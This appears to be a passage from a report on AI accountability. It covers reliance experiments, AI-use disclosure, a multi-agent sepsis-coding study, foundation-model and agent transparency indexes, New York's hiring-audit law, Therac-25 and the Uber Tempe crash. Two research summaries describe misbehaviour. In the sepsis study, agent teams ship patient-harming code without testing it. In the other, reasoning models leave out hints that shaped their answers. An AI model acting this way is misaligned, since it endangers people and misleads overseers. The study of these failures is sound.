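The results don't establish Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. Only intervals had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation, but point counterfactuals narrowly missed significance on the price estimates. This doesn't show that the two types differ, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between types. People made smaller errors on average when they let the AI decide, so relying on it more was probably wise here. But the experiment never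 varied the AI's accuracy, so it is unknown whether an interval would have kept people from relying on a bad estimate.

### Evidence people can open

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites, for example that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. It was right half the time. Participants could open two short documents of evidence in the same window, and then either used the AI's verdict or chose to "do more research". One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group read neither.

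People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Overall, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas Theta's users had clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Having no explanation made people read more, with 83% of the control group opening everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by co-author Sun (2026), reprints this experiment, so the two are one piece of evidence.

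The participants were much better than Theta's users at telling right advice from wrong, but they also had an easier task. They could turn down advice by choosing "Do more research", while Theta's users had to commit to yes or no. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim, whereas a recruiter with four hundred rejections to approve in a day has about a minute for each. The instructions also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable.

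Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources in Theta's answers may have worked mostly by looking credible, since so few people opened them. This could explain why people agreed more with Theta's right answers, but not why they agreed *less* with its wrong ones, which makes more sense if some of those who clicked discovered the mistake. But appearances clearly matter too. Warren's team had removed the sources' names from the documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable.

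Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, a tool that splits a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and marks the claims that have none. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't change the text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time, a cluttered screen and the effort of editing, though a study of 26 people could easily have missed a small effect on the edits. Still, anyone who measured only trust would have concluded that the tool made people more careful.

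### What the experiments on explanations add up to

In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, harmed it in five and had no explicit effect in six. These counts leave out four studies. The successful interventions mostly made people think harder. They included second opinions, explanations set out as logical deductions, and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people work on an answer before they see the AI's. Explanations that listed important features or gave similar examples had no effect, and showing the AI's uncertainty had none either.

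Some of the five harmful influences in the review are circumstances more than tools, such as difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, so the count does not mean that five types of explanation backfired. The count also ignores the size of each effect. Still, it is evidence against any general rule that explanations help, and many explainability requirements assume such a rule.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact, and should instead have qualified experts verify the models' outputs. The success of sources in Theta's answers gives this some support, because people did better when they could check an answer than when they were asked to trust it. But explanations can also show people what to check, so the two approaches may work best together.

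Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used novices, often paid crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Theta's users received $3.75 for about a quarter of an hour, and nothing depended on whether they were right about Brazil. People who lose nothing by being wrong have little reason to check. A recruiter has more reason, but she also has a quota, a manager and months to get used to the software. Short experiments include none of these conditions.

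### Players who knew the game

For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced trivia players who cared about the result, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players competed in nine teams, with 16 AI agents as teammates. For each of 1,440 parts of bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer for points.

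The teams and agents did better together than either did alone. By the paper's count, the teams missed 3.9% of the chances to take up a correct AI answer, and let a wrong one replace their own correct answer in 1.7% of cases. They relied on the AI slightly too little, whereas novices tend to rely on it too much. Their errors on bonus questions also fell with practice, from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

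Teams did worst when an agent repeated their mistake. If a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two agents gave the same answer, the rate at which the team passed over correct help rose to 64.5%, and the most skilled teams were especially prone to this. With only one agent, the two standard measures would have detected little of this, because the person and the AI would have agreed from the start. The same could happen in hiring. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps may take a low score for an applicant with one as confirmation, even though the model learned from recruiters to score such applicants lower.

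Some explanations did help these players. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues in the question. The agents' confidence scores were nearly useless for settling a disagreement, because picking the side with the higher score did about as well as chance.

In another part of the game, agents could answer without asking anyone unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than was ideal, when an agent might already have lost the team points. A hospital that waits for complaints before switching off automatic rejections would be making the same mistake, but rejected applicants rarely find out they have anything to complain about.

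### Telling people that AI was used

Disclosure can be simpler than explaining what an AI system did, as when an engineer tells a client that she used AI to draft a report. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this kind of openness in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments. Participants judged professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others who either did or didn't disclose that they had used AI. They consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it.

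Schilke and Reimann found this loss of trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and with several wordings. They attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI for such work isn't quite legitimate. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

NSPE's review board advised engineers to consider telling clients about AI partly because it expected openness to strengthen trust. These experiments suggest that openness reduces trust, at least at first. They also show why leaving disclosure to each engineer's judgment may not work well. Suppose an engineer loses one and a half times as much trust if she is exposed as she does if she discloses. If she cares only about trust, she does better to keep quiet unless the chance of being found out is more than two in three. A rule requiring all engineers to disclose wouldn't prevent the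 loss of trust, but it would stop engineers from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

These reactions don't establish whether the lost trust was deserved, because participants knew that someone had used AI but had little chance to learn how carefully that person had checked the result. In the NSPE case, Client W would have been right to trust the groundwater plans less, because the engineer had barely looked at them, but would have had less reason to distrust the report. Disclosing only that AI was used doesn't help a client tell the two apart, whereas describing what the engineer checked might, though such a description would be easier to exaggerate.

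### Having to answer for a decision

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports one of the few experiments on this subject. Students carried out a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. They made an error of omission if they missed a problem when the aid failed to warn them, and an error of commission if they followed a wrong instruction from the aid despite better information on their instruments. Students who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

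The effect depended on what students had to account for, since those who answered for other parts of the task didn't improve in the same way. The recruiter whose manager complains when she falls behind is also accountable, but for speed. If the hospital chain wants her to catch the model's mistakes, someone has to ask her about them.

Results from professionals are less clear. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This could mean that a sense of accountability makes pilots careful, or that careful pilots feel accountable. Pilots' licences also already depend on their conduct, so telling them they are accountable may add little. Most AI builders have no such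 licence, so an outside demand for accountability might affect them more, as it did the students.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares how they reached the decision, and hasn't revealed its own opinion. When people know the audience's opinion, they tend to adopt it. For example, a recruiter whose manager chose the hiring model and is proud of it can protect herself most easily by following the model's recommendations.

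These experiments concern people who use automated systems. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics affects the decisions of people who build such systems. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work, and told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code. The instruction had no observable effect on their decisions.

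This result is a reason not to expect much from circulating a code, but the experiment tested only a small part of what a code can do. Participants risked nothing by doing the right thing on paper, and many may have known what it was without the code. The engineers in Widder's interviews mostly knew what was wrong but lacked the power to change it. No one in the experiment had to defend a decision to a professional body, so the result doesn't show what an enforced code would achieve.

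### Teams of AI agents

With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same software project thirty times and change only who is responsible for what, which is hard to do with people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

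In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and the budget. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. That would cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across the group, before the cost of discharging the others.

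In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model. The teams made worse choices for patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6.

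To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own modules. They were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to notice that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about four points, so these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. However, the experimenters didn't assign the behaviours at random, so some other difference between the runs could explain part of this.

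They then tried several ways to close the gap:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Every programmer is told that it is personally responsible for the safety of the whole | Didn't close the gap |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager, who decides what to do | Didn't close the gap |
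| Group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is named safety lead and may change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Reliable with all five |

The second remedy, giving all eight agents the same duty, didn't get it done, though John Ladd may be right that sharing a duty doesn't reduce anyone's part in it. Reporting to the manager had different weaknesses. The manager could read the code but had no tools for editing it, and a programmer who never tested the whole program would have nothing to report.

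The safety lead had both a duty and the power to carry it out, which makes the role nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone. But the lead wasn't accountable in Bovens's sense, because no forum questioned it and it faced no consequences. The experiment supports giving one agent clear responsibility and authority, but doesn't test whether holding that agent to account afterwards would bring any further benefit. The document seems to have worked differently, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan's team infer that it made agents more cautious within their own modules.

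Results on other tasks were less dramatic. When agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. Together, the lead and the document mostly closed the gap, except with Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on this task. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command brought teams above the level of a single agent.

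All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. Anthropic also employs two of the co-authors and funded the work through its fellowship programme. Using a single agent as the standard is also debatable. A program that treats more patients catches more sepsis and costs more, and the experiment can't show how much a hospital ought to spend.

These results may not transfer directly to human teams. The agents' behaviour resembles that of the developers who told Widder and Nafus that harm was a matter for somebody further along the supply chain. But people worry about their jobs, resent being overruled and talk informally, so a human safety lead would need more than permission to edit files. She would also need access to the whole system. A lead at the vendor could remove the eleven-point deduction for career gaps but couldn't change the hospital chain's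 threshold, and a lead at the hospital chain could lower the threshold without learning about the deduction.

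## Audits of what AI developers and deployers disclose

A safety lead tracing the nurse's lost eleven points would probably start with what the vendor and its language model supplier had published. Several groups of outside researchers have measured how much such companies publish. Most counted disclosures, which is easier than checking whether the disclosures are true or whether anyone acted on them.

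### What developers disclose about their models

The vendor's supplier makes a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly survey, is the most detailed check on such suppliers. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

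The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A point shows only that a company disclosed something. On some questions, a company could earn the point by saying it lacked the information and naming the firm that had it.

| What a company could disclose | Companies that did, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
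| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added in training | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| The cost of building the model | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects the models have. They averaged 15% on five basic questions about the data, such as its size and languages. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact.

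Some of these gaps matter more to the vendor than others. Its engineers can manage without knowing how much electricity the supplier used. But if the training data might contain the test questions, they can't tell whether a high score in reading comprehension means that the model reads well or that it had already seen the answers. They also need to know whether the safeguards work, but most suppliers that list safeguards offer no evidence that they work.

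The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of its fall in 2025 may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, which came third, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier. One company said its team was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers didn't score them.

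Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled from public sources averaged 25. Companies with more to show may be more willing to take part, but those that take part can also publish new information in their reports.

### What developers disclose about agents

Less public information is available on the safety of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most agents did not disclose by default that they were AI, either to users or to other people they interacted with. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey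 and colleagues, 2025) had found ample information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agents themselves. This seems right, even though an agent's maker might argue that the model developer's safety tests already cover the agent. A model that gives harmless answers in a chat window can still do harm once it can send rejections overnight, and teams of agents in the sepsis experiment made worse choices than single agents running on the same model.

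However, an empty entry doesn't prove neglect, because a developer might have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried demonstrations but didn't test the agents' behaviour. They wrote "none found" where they could find no public information and "none" only where they could confirm that something didn't exist. They gave all the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

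### New York's law on hiring software

These indexes mostly measure what companies choose to disclose. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires disclosure from employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates in the city that they will use the tool and which qualifications it assesses. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

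The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Its main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though it isn't the legal test. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

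For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss how an employer uses the scores. Suppose the hospital chain is in New York and 100 men and 100 women apply. If 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the ratio of women to men is 0.92, which looks fine. But the chain shows its recruiters only applicants who score above 60 and rejects the rest. If 30 men and 18 women score above 60, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.6. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, and it would pick up the deduction for career gaps only through its effect on women or on a racial group.

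### Searching for the notices

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these disclosures. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked all the students' records and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed something. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

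Even trained students found the search frustrating. Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as audit reports were actually audit reports.

The search can't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, and the students wouldn't have seen these because they didn't apply for jobs. It may also be unaware of the law, waiting for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable report. Some of these are breaches and others aren't, so the public can't tell whether the employer is complying, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

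Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's definition. A tool counts only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The hospital chain never opens applications that score below 60, so the law would seem to cover it. If it told a recruiter to glance at each one, its lawyers could argue that the score was just one factor among several. Another hospital could use the same model slightly differently and have no obligations to its applicants under the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

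Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Consumer Reports, which wrote to employers for the study, relays the researchers' point in *New Research* that a company's lawyers may consider a published audit showing bias more dangerous than breaking the law, because rejected applicants could use it in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

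The first published results were consistent with employers hiding bad ones, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours over 18 months gathering 116 audits, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios. Some employers evidently do publish unfavourable results, but nobody outside the companies knows what the unpublished audits contain.

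### What the published audits leave out

Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

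*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. If 50 applicants of unknown sex are added to the 100 women of whom the tool selected 40, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2.

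On these assumptions, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The source of the data can also be a problem. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the hospital chain could post an audit based mostly on applicants to banks and airlines. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one report relied on applicants' scores produced by a random number generator. Random scores don't systematically differ between groups, so an audit of them will usually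 make a tool look fair, but it reveals nothing about the tool even if the arithmetic is correct.

### What the comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and identified one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

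The comptroller counted *potential* breaches, so the department did not necessarily overlook 16 real ones. But such a large disagreement over the same documents makes the department's reviews hard to rely on. Those documents were also only the ones that employers had been willing to post.

Relying on complaints also makes employers that send no notice less likely to be reported. The nurse can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that software scored her, and she would normally learn that from the notice. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024. A regulator could avoid this problem by inspecting employers at random, including those that had posted nothing, if it had the power to ask them what software they used.

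The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers writing about AI in employment, still listed the comptroller's report among three developments that showed where state and local rules were heading. Another was a change to Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that requires employers to give notice about AI and prohibits its discriminatory use. A rejected applicant in Illinois can therefore enforce the ban as well as the notice requirement.

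### Whether models account for themselves accurately

A company can disclose everything a law requires and still pass on a false account, because some of what it discloses comes from the model itself. A *reasoning model* writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the hiring product used one, the vendor might show recruiters this reasoning to explain a score. The explanation's value would depend on whether the written reasoning includes the factors that shaped the score.

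In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both did so less often on the harder set of questions.

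These omissions needn't be intended to deceive, since a model can learn to produce good answers without learning to describe everything that led to them. The test was also artificial. A model could use the hints without much reasoning, and Chen and colleagues allow that written reasoning might reveal more on tasks too difficult to do without it. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of what caused its decision. If the reasoning behind the nurse's score covers her qualifications but not the gap, the vendor still has to run her CV again with the gap filled to check whether it affected the score.

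### Secrecy and access for auditors

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. Companies that have spent heavily on computing power don't want competitors to learn how they use it. Applicants who knew that the hiring model deducts eleven points for a career gap could disguise their gaps, which would disadvantage those who listed theirs honestly. Wan and colleagues add a more self-interested reason, which is that companies facing copyright lawsuits have an incentive to say little about their training data.

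Security often justifies less secrecy than companies claim. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A general description can inform customers without helping a thief. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM said one of its models cost about $10 million, and companies that have spent far more may have more to lose from disclosure.

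Confidential access for auditors would address several of these objections. An independent auditor could sign a secrecy agreement, submit thousands of test CVs, examine the training data, and publish only the findings. Competitors and attackers would learn little, and applicants would find out that the model penalises career gaps without learning the exact rule. The auditor could answer some questions without seeing inside the model, by submitting pairs of CVs and comparing their scores.

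Local Law 144 requires an audit but doesn't guarantee this access. Employers usually lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's underlying systems and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process, and an audit of the tool alone would miss the hospital chain's threshold of 60.

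Confidentiality does less to reduce the fear of lawsuits, because a written finding of bias can be used against a company no matter who holds it. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such advice from opponents in court. That may help an employer correct the problems an audit finds, but the nurse would never see what the lawyers found. A law could instead protect employers from liability for what they publish, but rejected applicants might then lose evidence they need.

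The auditor's independence also matters. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. An auditor that depends on vendors for future work has a reason to be lenient, and secrecy makes leniency harder to detect. Audits that rely on confidential access would therefore be more convincing if auditors had to publish which version they tested, who paid them, and what the company refused to show them. Only five of the 13 foundation model developers in the index name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks.

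### Whether anyone acts on disclosures

Most of this evidence is about whether information is available, and much less is about whether anyone has used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't know whether the law was reducing discrimination in hiring, increasing it, or just making it harder to monitor. The transparency index has a similar limit, because a company earns the same point for publishing a risk test whether it delayed the release to fix the problems the test found or released the model without fixing them.

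One employer said it had stopped using hiring tools for its New York jobs, but it is unclear whether applicants benefited. An employer that goes back to human recruiters to avoid an audit may discriminate more than before, and no law requires it to publish its recruiters' impact ratios.

Repeated audits could provide better evidence if readers could compare them. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, and the reports often lacked a version number for the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive, run by the enforcement agency, that includes version numbers and the dates of the data. If the hospital chain's ratio for women rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in a year, a reader without this information couldn't tell whether the vendor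 had removed the deduction for career gaps or the auditor had used a different pool of applicants.

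## Accidents, court rulings and disputes inside companies

Audits mostly record what companies publish when nothing has visibly gone wrong. After an accident or a lawsuit, investigators can often obtain logs, emails and test results that no company would have volunteered. They can use these to work out what people knew at the time and who was held accountable for the outcome.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

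The accidents involving the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine Nissenbaum used to illustrate the problem of many hands, are among the best-documented software failures. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, regulators' files and the letters of the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

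The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. AECL's earlier machines had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the company left most of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

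Two faults could defeat the check. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. If she did this within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still moving, part of the machine stayed set for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and she could continue by pressing a single key. The other fault, which injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, was in a counter that could only hold numbers up to 255. Every 256th time, it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

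The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25 but hurt nobody, because its hardware shut off the beam. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that removing that hardware from the Therac-25 did as much harm as the bugs. AECL's first safety analysis had not considered software errors.

AECL's denials made things worse. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, its engineers blamed a switch, although they couldn't reproduce the failure, and claimed their repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima clinic reported an earlier injury, AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused it and that it knew of no similar cases. By then it knew about the Ontario patient, and a patient in Georgia had sued. AECL told the Tyler clinic much the same after its first accident in March. The clinic put the machine back into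 use, and a second patient received a fatal dose in April. The clinic's physicist and the operator then practised typing the correction quickly until they could produce the malfunction at will.

That demonstration made the problem much harder to deny. AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought this inadequate, declared the machine defective and made AECL submit a plan of corrections, which eventually included independent hardware. But the FDA had started late, partly because American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Each hospital therefore depended on AECL to learn what had happened at the others, until users began to share information directly.

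The hospitals had reason to rely on the machines, which had given tens of thousands of correct treatments, the kind of record a reliabilist would want. But that record did not show what could happen when operators typed quickly, and AECL withheld the few cases that should have changed the hospitals' minds.

The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* calls it short-sighted to blame the programmer, about whom little is known, because this overlooks poor maintenance at the clinics, gaps in the reporting rules and AECL's misleading tests. In Tyler, for example, the camera in the treatment room was unplugged, so the operator couldn't see that her patient was in trouble. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL managed the software is incomplete.

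### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on data from the car and video of the driver.

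The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

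Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's light supervision of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

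Uber had reason to know that drivers would stop paying attention. It had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and although a camera filmed the driver, managers rarely looked at the footage. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives by email that the cars were having too many accidents and that some drivers were poorly trained. The Information, a technology news site, published his warning in December 2018.

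Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was nearest the machine. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. It seems wrong that nobody at Uber faced a comparable demand to explain why one bored person was the last safeguard.

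The investigation and the prosecution also differed because prosecutors need a defendant who committed a particular crime, and Vasquez was easy to identify, whereas the NTSB can examine everyone's part in an accident. The NTSB can't punish anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps it get candid answers. It is still a forum by Bovens's definition, because a finding of "inadequate safety culture" is a seriously embarrassing consequence, though a milder one than a criminal record.

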